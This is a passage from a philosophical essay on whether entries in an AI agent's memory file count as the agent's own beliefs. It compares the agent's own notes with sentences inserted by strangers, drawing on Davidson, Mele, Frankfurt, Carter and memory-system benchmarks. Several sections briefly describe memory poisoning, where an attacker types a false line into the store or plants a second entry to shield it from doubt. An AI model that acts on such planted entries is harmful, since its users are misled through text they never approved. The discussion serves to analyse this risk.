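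A current engineering proposal is similarly indifferent to origin. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi set aside the past-endorsement condition as tentative and work out how often an agent can afford to consult its store. Let $r$ be the time a reasoning step takes, $c$ the time one retrieval takes and $f$ the number of retrievals per step. Memory then uses $fc$ out of a total of $r + fc$. If the designer lets memory use at most a share $\beta$ of the total, the largest affordable number of retrievals is

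$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

Khan and Lipizzi count a store as the agent's working memory if it is fast enough and the agent's loop regularly consults it. If an agent spends 10 per cent of each one-second reasoning step on retrieval, it has time for about 953 retrievals per step when it searches a store inside its own process. An agent that relies on a cloud database and a networked encoder, which turns text into numbers for searching, has time for only 0.36 of a retrieval, so it can't check its memory at every step.

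The main experiment changed only the speed of the store, not what a lookup would return. Agents worked through 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates of earlier ones, and could see only their last four exchanges. Before an agent investigated an alert, program code checked the store for an earlier investigation if the lookup fitted within a limit of 100 milliseconds per turn. With the fast store, the agents investigated none of the 12 duplicates again. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, no lookup fitted within the limit, and the agents repeated 7.2 investigations on average.

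The experiment supports the claim that access affects the role a store can play, but agents could do well without very fast access. Agents that received the store's contents once at the start of each turn repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations on average, depending on the model, which was not significantly different from the result with the fast store. Khan and Lipizzi did not vary who supplied the entries, and they leave for later work the question of how an agent should decide what to trust. Speed is also a property of the whole store, so it can't distinguish a stranger's sentence from an agent's own note in the same store.

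### Davidson's Swampman

The claim that the same role always means the same mental state conflicts with theories that say minds depend on their history. Donald Davidson introduced the standard test case in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). In it, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to keep writing his articles, and nobody notices a difference.

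Davidson denied that the Swampman has thoughts. It can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and it means nothing by its words, because it did not learn them in circumstances that would give them meaning. Millikan's theory of proper functions also implies that an accidental duplicate lacks beliefs, since no history of selection has given its inner states a function.

The case for granting the Swampman beliefs is that they would explain his behaviour well. If he wants coffee and goes to Davidson's kitchen, the obvious explanation is that he believes there is coffee there, and the same assumption predicts where he will go for coffee tomorrow. A functionalist who defines belief by present dispositions has to grant him beliefs, because the Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions. A defender of the historical view can reply that a theory of what beliefs are in the actual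 world need not fit intuitions about such a bizarre coincidence. That reply defends the theory against the example, but it does not explain why we should deny that the Swampman has beliefs when attributing them to him predicts his behaviour so well.

If the Swampman has beliefs from the start, a state can be a belief even if nobody ever learned or accepted it. In that case, an inserted entry isn't disqualified as a belief just because the agent never endorsed it. A bad history, such as deception, might still disqualify an entry even though having no history doesn't, but that would need a separate argument.

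Even if the Swampman has no beliefs, that shows little about inserted entries, because an agent with an inserted entry has a history that the Swampman lacks. People wrote the text on which the model trained, programmers have an established use for the word "Redis", and the memory store has a designed function. The inserted sentence draws on this history as much as the agent's own note does. Any doubt about whether training gives a model's words meaning applies to both entries. Davidson and Millikan require a history that makes thought possible, but this doesn't mean the agent must have accepted each thing it believes.

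### Do typical causes belong to the role?

Even a functionalist can deny that the two Redis entries play the same role. Clark's argument relies on a version of functionalism that, as Wadham describes it in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, takes the roles of mental states from our everyday understanding of people. On this version, a belief is roughly a state that is typically caused by suitable perceptions, interacts suitably with other beliefs, and combines with desires to produce suitable actions. Gertler's version of the argument emphasises the notebook's effects on Otto's behaviour and conscious thoughts. But if causes are also part of the role, a note the agent wrote after watching its tests fail may fit the role better than an entry an attacker typed into the file.

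Philosophers disagree about how much detail belongs in the role. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, discusses Mark Sprevak's argument that functionalists must describe roles very broadly to allow for Martians whose minds resemble ours but have a different physical basis. One such Martian might store memories as ink marks inside its head. A role broad enough to include those marks would also include the ones in Otto's notebook.

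Sprevak then imagines that his computer contains a program for calculating dates in the Mayan calendar, which he has never run and doesn't know about. A Martian might have the same procedure in its head from birth, as an accidental by-product of its genes, and never use it. Sprevak argues that a functionalist must count the Martian's procedure as a mental process, and therefore the computer program too. He finds this absurd and takes it as a reason to reject functionalism. The Martian did not acquire its procedure by perceiving, learning or accepting anything, so a functional role broad enough to include it can't require an entry to be acquired in one of those ways.

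Functionalists can resist this argument. According to Drayson, Wheeler replies that creatures with different bodies could have minds like ours even if not everything in a Martian's head is mental. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* distinguishes an account of psychological states in general from an account of one type, such as human belief. The account of human belief can include relations to consciousness or deliberate judgement, even if Martians have a different set of states. A functionalist could likewise include typical causes in the role of belief.

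It still wouldn't follow that every belief must have a typical cause. Some categories do require a particular cause, which is why a burn from a lamp is not a sunburn even if it looks like one. But a headache with an unusual cause is still a headache. Belief seems more like a headache, since Inga appears to believe the address that the surgeon put into her memory.

Wadham gives a general reason for this, using a comparison from the functionalists Frank Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell. A pen typically contains ink, has a nib, fits in the hand and is used for writing. An object can lack any one of these features and still be a pen, but a drumstick lacks too many. Beliefs also have typical features, including sensitivity to evidence and distinctive causes and effects, and no single one is essential. David Lewis describes a determined deceiver who always acts as though his mental states were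 different. He still has beliefs, although they don't guide his actions in the usual way. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts what comes to mind. It would be strange to say he has no memory of them. If a state can be a belief without its typical effects, it can presumably be one without its typical cause.

An unusual origin may still matter in combination with other differences. Wadham objects that Clark shows only that each difference between Otto and Inga is not decisive on its own, which leaves open whether they are decisive together. Otto's notebook entries are already unusual for beliefs in several ways. For example, he would lose access to them if he were blinded. If an agent's own note only just counts as a belief, an inserted entry that has the same peculiarities and also an unusual origin might not count.

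That is the best functionalist argument that origin matters, but it doesn't separate an agent's own notes from inserted entries. Being told something and reading it are typical causes of belief, so a sentence that a user dictates or that the agent reads on a web page can have a fairly ordinary history. The least typical entry is one that somebody types directly into the file while the agent isn't running, and it could be a user's careful correction or an attacker's lie.

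### When origin leaves a trace

Entries in real stores seldom match as perfectly as the two Redis notes. An agent that discovered the need for Redis may also have saved the error message and a description of how it fixed the tests. If a user asks how it knows about Redis, it can cite these records, while an agent that copied the sentence from a web page may have nothing to cite. The entries then play different roles, and premise 2 is false. An origin-blind functionalist can accept this result, because the difference comes from the supporting records, which would have the same effect if someone had forged them.

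Suppose that an agent has no record of an entry's source but would delete the entry if it learned that a stranger had supplied it. This disposition does not distinguish the two Redis notes. If both agents were told that a stranger had supplied the line, they would be equally likely to delete it, because the agents and their stores are identical. The only difference is that the message would be true for one agent and false for the other.

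An agent can believe an entry and still be ready to drop it. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, though she would stop believing it if she learned that her source had invented the address. Sensitivity to evidence is one of Wadham's typical features of belief, so an entry that the agent would keep whatever it learned about the source would be less like a belief in that respect.

A record of an entry's origin affects how the agent uses the entry only if that information can reach the agent. In Claude Managed Agents, for example, a line in the version history doesn't change how the model treats an entry if nobody acts on the line and no software loads it into the context window. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a model can notice subtler traces of origin, such as unfamiliar wording.

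### Only what the agent is thinking now

Gertler avoids the conclusion about Otto by rejecting the counterpart of premise 1, the claim that the standing beliefs in his brain are mental states in the full sense. She agrees that his notebook is as much a part of his mind as those beliefs. But on her occurrent-only view, neither belongs to the self in the sense that matters for explaining behaviour and telling persons apart.

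One of Gertler's arguments imagines that Twin Otto misreads his own handwriting and takes "51st" for "53rd". He walks to 53rd Street, just as Otto does, because the two men have the same occurrent belief. The notebook affects where he goes only by affecting what he consciously believes. If Otto's thoughts stay the same, changing the notebook makes no difference to his walk, so she thinks the notebook is no more active than the features Putnam and Burge described.

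But similar reasoning would make Otto's occurrent, or conscious, belief superfluous too. Changing that belief would not change his walk if the signals from his brain to his legs stayed the same. An earlier cause can matter even though it works through a later one. A standing belief also explains why Otto heads for 53rd Street every time he wants to visit the museum, which a single occurrent belief does not.

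Another of Gertler's arguments concerns what would follow if standing states could produce behaviour without any conscious thought in between. If Otto programmed a robot with the information in his notebook, then by Clark and Chalmers's standards the robot would contain some of his standing beliefs. The movements those beliefs caused would seem to count as his behaviour, even if the robot hit his knee and made his leg jerk. In a mild version of this situation in Khan and Lipizzi's experiment, program code checks the store and blocks a repeated investigation without the model reading the entry. Whether that counts as the agent remembering depends on whether the agent includes the code or only the model.

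Clark and Chalmers call the occurrent-only view extreme, though they admit it may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto believes what is in his notebook. They object that it reduces a person to a bundle of momentary states and threatens the continuity of the self. Gertler replies that a person's conscious states can belong together because one lasting organism produces them, even if the information stored in that organism is not strictly part of the self. Similarly, cars from one factory form a unified group because the same factory made them, although the factory is not one of the cars. It is less clear what would unify an AI agent's states in this way, since the same model can serve many agents at once and an agent's memory store may be much of what connects its sessions.

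*Two versions of the extended mind thesis* also treats the status of standing states as the more interesting issue, because it points to a possible tension in our idea of a mind. On Gertler's view, the agent could fully believe the Redis sentence only after reading it, but it is hard to say when a language model has an occurrent belief. The first lines of MEMORY.md stay in the context window during a session, but that can't be enough to make them occurrent beliefs, because a user's false claim may also stay there after the model has corrected it.

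Gertler's view does not make origin any more important once the agent has read an entry. She imagines Elsa, whose occurrent beliefs an evil demon controls. The demon is always available, Elsa gets beliefs from him without effort, and she can't help accepting them. If she once mistook him for a benevolent being and willingly let him choose her beliefs, the case arguably meets even the past-endorsement condition. Gertler objects that Clark and Chalmers would then have to count the demon as part of Elsa's mind, although he is plainly an outside influence. Dropping the past-endorsement condition would make this worse, because he would then count even without her consent. Yet Gertler has no doubt that the occurrent beliefs he causes are Elsa's.

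## Does a belief need the right history to be the believer's own?

Gertler counts the beliefs that the demon causes as Elsa's because Elsa is the one who holds them. In another sense they aren't hers, since she had no part in forming them and can't resist them. Even if they all happened to be true, many philosophers would deny that any of them were knowledge. Whether she has a belief, whether it is authentically her own and whether it is knowledge are separate questions. A belief's history may bear on the last two without settling the first.

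A man who grew up in a closed religious community might have heard only its founder's account of local history. If he teaches this account to his children and plans his year around its anniversaries, anyone explaining his behaviour would say that he believes it. They could still reasonably ask whether the belief is his own, because he never had a chance to consider any other. If the founder made up the stories and one happened to be true, the man's belief in that story would be true but would not be knowledge.

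Mele (2022), in *Autonomy and Beliefs*, describes a woman who is deceived by a fraudster into investing all her savings with him. She believes the investment is sound, and she may have reasoned carefully from what he told her. Mele argues that she may still not be investing autonomously, because of facts about her beliefs. His argument relies on her having the false belief, so the deception can't also be a reason to deny that she has it.

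### Ann, Beth and the dean

The best-known argument that authenticity depends on history comes from Mele's earlier book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his example, Ann and Beth are philosophers in the same department. Ann works extraordinarily long hours because she values philosophy above everything else, and she came to value it in the ordinary way, with time to reconsider. Beth is just as talented but has other interests and works less. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has psychologists identify the values that drive Ann, then has brainwashers give Beth those values and remove any that compete with them. Beth knows nothing about this. She is now as devoted to philosophy as Ann, and she approves of her priorities when she thinks about them.

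Mele judges that Ann is autonomous in this part of her life and that Beth is not. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) explains why such cases, which he calls psychological twins, support a historical theory of autonomy. If two people have the same values, beliefs and abilities, then under a theory based only on the present, either both are autonomous or neither is. Anyone who wants to distinguish between them has to consider how their minds came to be that way.

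Mele does not reject a value merely because it came from outside. In the version of his account that Weimer quotes, a person is compelled to have an attitude if:

1. she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values; and
2. the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it, because her own psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions in which she could, and they won't arise without her.

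On Mele's account, a compelled attitude is not authentic, and nobody can have one autonomously. An attitude isn't compelled if the person arranged the bypassing herself, as Beth would have done if she had hired the brainwashers. It also isn't compelled if the person has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, unless those attitudes are also unsheddable and came from bypassing she didn't arrange.

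As Weimer reads Mele's account, an attitude can be authentic despite the bypassing if the person can get rid of it, so the test is only partly about the past. If Beth could reconsider her new devotion to philosophy next week and give it up, Mele's condition would not count against it.

Weimer gives the present even more weight. He takes from Mele the example of Alice, an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous but can't stop wanting the drug. Nothing bypassed her control when she acquired the desire, yet she is no longer autonomous with respect to it. Weimer adds a second addict, who has the willpower to give up heroin if she judged that she should, but whose addiction prevents her from thinking clearly about it. He concludes that autonomy also requires being able to recognise when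 one should give up an attitude and to act on that judgement.

Being unable to change one's mind isn't always a failure of autonomy. When Martin Luther declared that he could "do no other", his convictions may still have been his own. But Weimer imagines that on the night before Luther's hearing, someone showed him reliable evidence that the biblical passages behind his reforms were inauthentic, inserted a generation earlier by a rebellious translator. If Luther couldn't take in this evidence, or couldn't revise his views in response, we might begin to doubt his autonomy. His autonomy then depends on what he can do when he learns of the insertion, rather than on the insertion alone.

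### Does it matter who installed the approval?

Harry Frankfurt's theory, by contrast, implies that Beth's new values are her own, because she approves of them. He holds that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, roughly meaning that she wants to have it, wants it to lead her to act, and has no conflicting attitude at a still higher level. One of his examples is an addict who would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but is happy to be moved by his craving. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, notes that on Frankfurt's view this willing addict can be responsible for taking the drug, while an addict who rejects the same craving may not be. In structural theories like Frankfurt's, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how her attitudes fit together now.

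Critics object that the brainwashers could have installed her approval too. If a desire becomes hers because she has a further desire to be moved by it, we can ask what makes the further desire hers, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin added a restriction on history in his early work to deal with this. He held that a person who identifies with a motive may still lack autonomy if other people decisively influenced her, in certain ways, to identify with it. But Frankfurt has continued to insist that even the most invasive manipulation leaves a person responsible if she has the right attitudes to the desires that move her.

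Talbert defends a similar conclusion without relying on levels of desire. In another of Mele's examples, manipulators turn a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she maliciously injures someone, the victim can reasonably blame her, because she treated his injury as no reason to stop. Her action expresses ill will towards him even if she had no part in becoming someone who weighs reasons that way. This is good evidence that she has her new attitudes and acts on them, but weaker evidence that they are authentically hers. Talbert recognises that a historicist can accept that she shows ill will and still deny that the outlook behind it belongs to her.

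In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza combine a test of how a person responds to reasons now with a test of history. They focus on the mechanism that produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, and it must be the person's own, which it becomes when she takes responsibility for it. To do that, she must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for what she does. These beliefs about herself must also be appropriately based on her evidence, a requirement meant to prevent a manipulator from simply installing them.

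A person takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, so she doesn't have to do it again each time she acts. Once she has accepted responsibility for acting on her own deliberation, her acceptance covers later decisions she reaches by deliberating, but not decisions that a hidden device triggers in her brain. Some philosophers doubt that responsibility requires any such view of oneself. Someone convinced by philosophical arguments that nobody is ever a fair target of blame would not seem to escape blame by believing this.

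### Carrying the theories over to belief

Frankfurt's test does not transfer easily to belief. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, point out that a person who wants to have a belief, and wants it to guide her actions, is close to wishful thinking. Requiring her to believe that she has the belief doesn't help either, because people can have beliefs they don't recognise in themselves. They think Michael Bratman's theory carries over better. He holds that a desire is a person's own if she has a policy of treating it as providing reasons. A belief could likewise be her own if she has a policy of treating its content as providing reasons.

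Mele's test also needs some changes to apply to belief. The capacities that a manipulator bypasses would be capacities for assessing evidence. The test's notion of shedding an attitude also has to change, because nobody can drop an ordinary belief at will. If somebody offered Inga money to stop believing that the museum is on 53rd Street, she couldn't do it, but the belief would still be hers. She could give it up if she learned that the museum had moved. A belief should therefore count as impossible to shed if the person would keep it however strong the evidence against it became.

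Sayre-McCord and Smith propose a different test, which uses only features that beliefs and desires share. A person can be equally confident in two beliefs even when one is much more stable. Their example is a mother who is equally sure that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football. A few results could change her mind about the team, but almost nothing would change her mind about her son. They call stable beliefs robust and unstable ones fragile, and argue that a person's robust beliefs are her own because they make up her distinctive view of the world.

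It doesn't matter whether a belief is stable because the evidence for it is overwhelming or because of wishful thinking or brainwashing. Sayre-McCord and Smith want to allow for facts about ourselves that we dislike. A man may sincerely deny being a sexist, yet a stable set of sexist beliefs may still be part of how he sees the world. They therefore separate the question of which beliefs are a person's own from which should be her own if she is to be autonomous, so a belief produced by brainwashing can be hers even if it isn't autonomous.

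On Mele's theory, someone who can't shed an implanted attitude has a reason to disown it, whereas on Sayre-McCord and Smith's theory, the same resistance to change helps make the attitude her own. Both theories can be right, because Mele's is about self-government and Sayre-McCord and Smith's is about what a person is like.

The robustness test gives surprising results for the Redis sentence. A careful agent that discovered the need for Redis would give up the sentence as soon as the tests passed without it. The belief is fragile for a good reason, yet the robustness test would not count it as the agent's own. The test would count an attacker's instruction as the agent's own if the agent kept following it whatever it learned. A line that stays in a file because nobody opens the file is not robust in the relevant way either, because Sayre-McCord and Smith rely mainly on whether a belief would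 resist change if challenged, and an unread line has not been challenged.

### Knowing what a device tells you

Keith Lehrer uses the example of Mr Truetemp to object to reliabilism, the view that a true belief is knowledge if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without knowing where they come from or why they are reliable. Lehrer argues that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. The objection works only if Truetemp believes what the device causes him to think, since otherwise a reliabilist could say that he lacks knowledge because he has no belief. Lehrer therefore assumes that a device someone else implanted can cause a person to have a belief.

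J. Adam Carter develops the example in *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), where he argues that knowledge requires autonomous belief. *Internalism, Externalism, and Autonomous Belief*, a chapter of the book, adapts the idea of bypassing from work on autonomous attitudes. A belief lacks the autonomy that knowledge needs if it came about in a way that bypassed or pre-empted the person's cognitive abilities and she can't easily shed it. Its origin matters little if she can drop it as soon as she evaluates it critically.

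Carter's view is stricter than Mele's in one respect. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange their own manipulation, but Carter, according to the review of *Autonomous Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, holds that Truetemp would not know the temperature even if he had consented to the implant. Both views can be reasonable, because when someone agrees to have a device installed, its effects may be their own doing even if they don't use their own abilities to form the resulting beliefs.

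The review also raises the possibility that Carter has put the requirement in the wrong place. Perhaps the justification for a belief has to belong to the person, rather than the belief itself. Or perhaps a state has to come about in a particular way to be a belief at all. This would make origin decisive for the Redis sentence, but Truetemp's case gives it little support. He plans his day and chooses his clothes according to the thoughts the device produces, and he would tell anyone who asked that they were true. We can say that he doesn't know the temperature and still say that he put on a coat because he believed it was cold.

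Pritchard (2010) and Roberts (2012) also think that knowledge requires more than reliability. Wikforss describes their proposals as ways to avoid the conclusion that people know everything on their phones. For Pritchard, a reliable process has to be integrated into a person's cognitive character, so that she deserves significant credit for getting things right. Otto meets this standard because he chose to rely on a notebook and takes trouble to maintain it. He would not meet it if somebody had fitted him with a reliable device and he had no idea why it was reliable. Roberts requires a person to grasp, at least implicitly, the standards that apply to her way of solving a problem, and to be sensitive to them.

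Wikforss objects to tests like these on the grounds that perceptual beliefs form automatically, so ordinary sight would fail them. She also doubts that being implicitly guided by a standard differs from merely behaving in accordance with it. And requiring responsibility may not exclude the cases it was meant to. Lotte, a character Wikforss borrows from Katalin Farkas, downloads a 37-volume history and trusts it completely. Suppose Lotte first interviews experts to make sure it is the best work available, and always keeps it with her. She has been thoroughly responsible, but she still isn't an expert on the history.

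A defender could answer that sight is part of a person's cognitive character even though she never chose it. This is plausible, but it weakens the link between knowledge and deliberate responsibility, and it makes whether an ability belongs to someone's cognitive character depend mostly on integration. An AI agent didn't choose its memory system either. If its habit of consulting the store is well integrated with its other abilities, that holds whether it is reading its own discovery or a stranger's sentence. The agent contributed more to getting the answer right in the first case, where it ran tests to establish that Redis was needed, than in the second, where it relied on what the stranger wrote. People gain knowledge from strangers too, but they usually need some ability to tell which strangers to trust.

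Origin matters even more directly to remembering. In *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory*, Carter and Kallestrup start from Sven Bernecker's minimal conditions for remembering a fact. The person must represent the fact now and must have represented the same fact, or something close enough, in the past. What she represents must be true, and her present representation must have a suitable causal connection to the past one. The last condition rules out relearning. Suppose a woman sees a car accident, describes it to a friend, and then loses all memory of it after a blow to the head. The friend later repeats her account to her. Her original experience helped to cause what she now believes, but not in a suitable way, so she doesn't remember the accident.

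By this standard, if somebody types a true sentence into MEMORY.md while the agent isn't running, the agent can't remember that fact when it first reads the sentence, unless it had represented the fact earlier. The agent may still believe it. A sentence that the agent copied from a web page may meet the standard, because the agent processed that content earlier. It is disputed whether reading the copied sentence again counts as remembering or relearning, and the same dispute applies to a note of the agent's own discovery. Carter and Kallestrup raise this problem for Otto, whose notebook may seem more like the friend than like a memory.

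### Thoughts that seem to belong to someone else

Some people with schizophrenia report thoughts in their minds that they insist are another person's, which psychiatrists call thought insertion. On the usual philosophical analysis, the patient owns such a thought, because it occurs in her mind and she is aware of it from the inside, but she lacks the sense of having produced it. Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome argued in 2009 that patients typically lack both ownership and authorship, because they neither ascribe the thought to themselves nor endorse its content for reasons of their own.

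Authorship in this sense already includes a kind of endorsement. If we use the word more narrowly, to mean producing a thought, then having a thought, producing it and endorsing it are separate things. The patient has the thought, and presumably her own brain produced it, but she doesn't endorse it. She might even agree with what it says and still insist that someone else is thinking it. A novelist who makes up a lie for a character also produces a sentence without endorsing it, and we wouldn't count the lie among her beliefs.

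The patient also believes that another person put the thought there, and this belief is distinct from the thought itself. Wikforss argues that delusions can be beliefs if they have some connection to evidence and lead to further beliefs and actions. She discusses Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a close relative because the relative's face no longer produces the usual feeling. By similar reasoning, the patient's explanation of the inserted thought could be a belief even though the thought is not.

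An AI agent is more likely to make the opposite mistake. Where the patient disowns a thought that came from her, the agent may treat a sentence inserted by someone else as its own note. In both cases, the sense of where a thought came from doesn't establish its real source. A thought can also be present without being a belief, just as a false claim can stay in the context window after the model has corrected it.

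### Nobody chose their first beliefs

One objection to historical theories concerns childhood. Children absorb their first beliefs and values from the people around them, long before they can assess them. If an attitude were authentic only when a person had accepted it in light of other authentic attitudes, nobody could acquire a first authentic attitude, and so no later attitude could be authentic either.

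Mele's theory avoids the regress because it requires only that a person's history not contain a certain kind of bypassing. It doesn't require an act of acceptance. A small child hasn't yet developed the relevant capacities, so her parents can't bypass them. This seems too generous to the parents. If they train a two-year-old so thoroughly that she can never question their politics, they bypass nothing, although the same treatment at 15 would count against the resulting views being her own. Another reply treats an attitude instilled in a child as inauthentic if it will undermine her responsibility for what she does as an adult. This handles the indoctrinated child better, but it makes authenticity depend on what her upbringing prevents her from doing, not on whether other people supplied her views.

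Fischer distinguishes designing a person from interfering with one. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* discusses his treatment of Derk Pereboom's examples of Professor Plum, whose actions other agents intentionally determine. Fischer thinks Plum can be morally responsible if the designers fix everything at the beginning of his life and then leave him alone. If they manipulate him directly just before he acts, Fischer thinks he is not responsible, because the mechanism that produces the action is not his own. This reply fits common reactions to the two cases. But the designers get exactly the action they intended in both cases, so Fischer has to explain why it should matter so much when they intervene, and he relies on his account of ownership to explain it.

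Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, suggest that on Mele's account a robot might have every capacity that moral agency usually requires and still lack autonomy, because engineers made it what it is. The bypassing condition doesn't obviously imply this, since engineers who build a robot from scratch have no earlier capacities to bypass. One could say the same of the training that gives a language model its general abilities. But whatever the right view of training, neither reply about childhood applies to an entry in the model's memory store, because the model already has its abilities when someone writes to the store.

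### Reviewing a stranger's entry

Many philosophers think that an inherited belief becomes a person's own when the person later examines it, as children can do with what they learned from their parents. An agent can examine a memory entry too. Suppose the Redis sentence reached MEMORY.md from a stranger's web page and the agent reads it in a later session. The agent might notice nothing wrong and leave the line there. Or it might run the tests with and without Redis, ready to delete the line if the results contradict it, and find that they pass only when Redis is running.

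The table applies each account to these possibilities, on the assumption that an agent can have the attitudes the account requires.

| Account | Before any review | After a glance | After running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past endorsement | Unmet if copying was not acceptance | Partly met at most | Met, if acceptance need only explain why the line is still there |
| Frankfurt's approach, adapted to belief | Not yet the agent's own | The agent's own if it now treats the line as a reason | The same |
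| Mele | Not compelled if the agent can give it up | The same | The same |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Depends on whether using the store is the agent's own mechanism | The same | The same |
| Sayre-McCord and Smith | The agent's own only if robust | Little change | More robust if the agent keeps the results |
| Carter, on knowledge | Doubtful if copying bypassed its abilities and it can't easily shed the line | The same | Much better, since its own abilities now support the belief |

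Mele's theory is historical, but it doesn't exclude most inserted entries. An agent that can recognise and delete a bad line isn't stuck with it, even if a stranger's wording bypassed the agent's judgement when it copied the line. The theory does exclude an entry that keeps the agent from rejecting it, for example by persuading the agent to ignore any evidence against it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory applies to the memory store as a whole, and its result depends on how we describe the mechanism. If the agent has taken responsibility for acting on whatever is in its memory file, that includes the stranger's sentence, but if it has taken responsibility only for acting on notes it saved itself, that excludes a line an attacker typed into the file.

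The true origin matters more in a test by John Christman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, he holds that a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she acquired it. Applied to belief, the test can give different results for the two identical Redis agents, because each has to consider its own real history. One would learn about its test runs and the other about a stranger's web page. The second agent might then delete its note while the first kept its own, even though both would respond in the same way to the same information. Weimer objects that the result depends on what the person now thinks, and brainwashers can make their victim approve of the brainwashing. An attacker could similarly plant a second entry praising the web page.

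A person who examines a belief usually remembers some of the reasons for it. But an agent that checks an entry and leaves it exactly as it was begins its next session with the same weights and the same store as if it had never checked. A historical theory can still count the entry as reviewed, but a structural theory can't, because nothing in the agent's present state reflects the review. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, contrasts theories that define autonomy by structure or procedure with theories that require a capacity to recognise and respond to norms. An agent may keep that capacity from one session to the next, so it could check the entry again, but being able to check an entry is different from having already accepted it.

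The agent can solve this problem by saving the test results beside the sentence, but forged records would have the same effect. If the agent had copied identical results from the stranger's web page, the sentence would be equally its own under structural theories, but not under a theory that requires an actual review.

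## Does an agent endorse the notes it writes?

If an agent finds by testing that the API tests need Redis and saves a note saying so, the note seems to meet the past-endorsement condition as well as any entry could, because the agent had evidence for the claim and saved it for that reason. But the condition requires an act of acceptance, and saving a sentence may not be one. People write down things they don't accept, such as a message for a colleague or a rumour they mean to check.

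### How a note gets written

In Claude Code, the model that does the work also decides what to save. It saves what it expects to be useful later, which can include claims it hasn't accepted as true. After a single failed test, for example, it might save "the API tests need Redis" when this is only a guess.

In other systems, a separate process, often another call to a language model, writes the notes by extracting facts from the conversation. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, built a benchmark to find where this goes wrong. They constructed long conversations between users and assistants, marked about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store, and tested extraction, updating and question answering separately. The systems introduced errors when extracting and updating facts, and these errors led to wrong answers.

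In one of their examples, a user says a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their old dislike. The assistant replies that the user has overcome the dislike, but the memory system records that the user dislikes parrots. This entry contradicts the assistant's reply, so it is hard to see how the assistant could have endorsed it. In another example, the assistant wrongly recalls that friends called Linda and Mark supported the user. The user's reply names Linda and Joseph, but the system still stores Mark. The assistant did assert this, but the user had corrected it before the system stored it.

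A separate process can also have better evidence than the agent had while working. *Memory as Belief* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting lessons from several attempts at the same problem, each labelled a success or a failure. The prompt instructs the model to trust successful attempts over failed ones when they conflict, and allows only a warning or a check to perform if every attempt failed. No single attempt provides this comparison, so a lesson may be well supported even though the agent never accepted it while working.

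To test whether an agent accepts a note that a user dictates or only follows the instruction to write it, the user can ask it to save something that its own recent work contradicts. For example, the user might ask it to record that the tests need Redis just after they have passed without it. An agent that objects is assessing what it writes, whereas one that saves the note anyway may only be taking dictation.

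### What could count as acceptance

The table compares four possible signs that an agent accepted a note when it wrote it.

| Possible sign | Agent saves its own finding | Separate process extracts it | User dictates it | Does it need consciousness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion | Yes, if the model believes what it writes | Doubtful, since the process may only report the conversation | No, if the agent only transcribes | Only if belief does |
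| Selection from alternatives | Yes, if it considered other explanations | Possible, if the process compares several attempts | Usually not | No |
| Checking against evidence | Yes, after a suitable test | Possible, if the records include results | Only if the agent checks first | No |
| Willingness to act on it | Yes, if it already relies on the finding | Unknown until the agent uses the note | Unknown until the agent uses the note | No |

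The past-endorsement condition refers to conscious endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers count towards belief but do not strictly require. In the online discussion of Aizawa's post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers explains that by endorsing information he and Clark meant, more or less, occurrently believing it. Aizawa objects that the conditions explain little if endorsing is just believing. Chalmers replies that using occurrent belief to explain standing belief is not a problem. That seems fair for Otto, who clearly has occurrent beliefs. For a language model, we must first establish whether it believed the sentence when it wrote it.

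Sincere assertion can't establish that an agent believes its note, because an assertion is sincere only if the speaker believes it. The other three signs are easier to observe, but none is enough alone. A model may select a sentence because it is useful, a simple script can check a sentence without believing anything, and an agent may start Redis only as a precaution. The three signs are more convincing together. Suppose an agent considers whether a wrong port number caused the failure, runs a test that rules this out, and then relies on Redis for the rest of the session. It has acted as we would expect of someone who accepted the explanation, whether or not it was conscious of anything.

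In the same discussion, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes this robust endorsement from a shallow kind, which is merely assenting to a sentence. Someone who guesses that a coin will land heads commits to an answer without believing it. A model that must write an entry at every write step might endorse its notes only in this shallow sense.

Some designs add an explicit act of approval. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes querying a model several times about a candidate fact before storing it. If $s_i$ is the support score from query $i$, $K$ the number of queries and $\theta$ the threshold, the system stores the fact only when

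$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i>\theta$$

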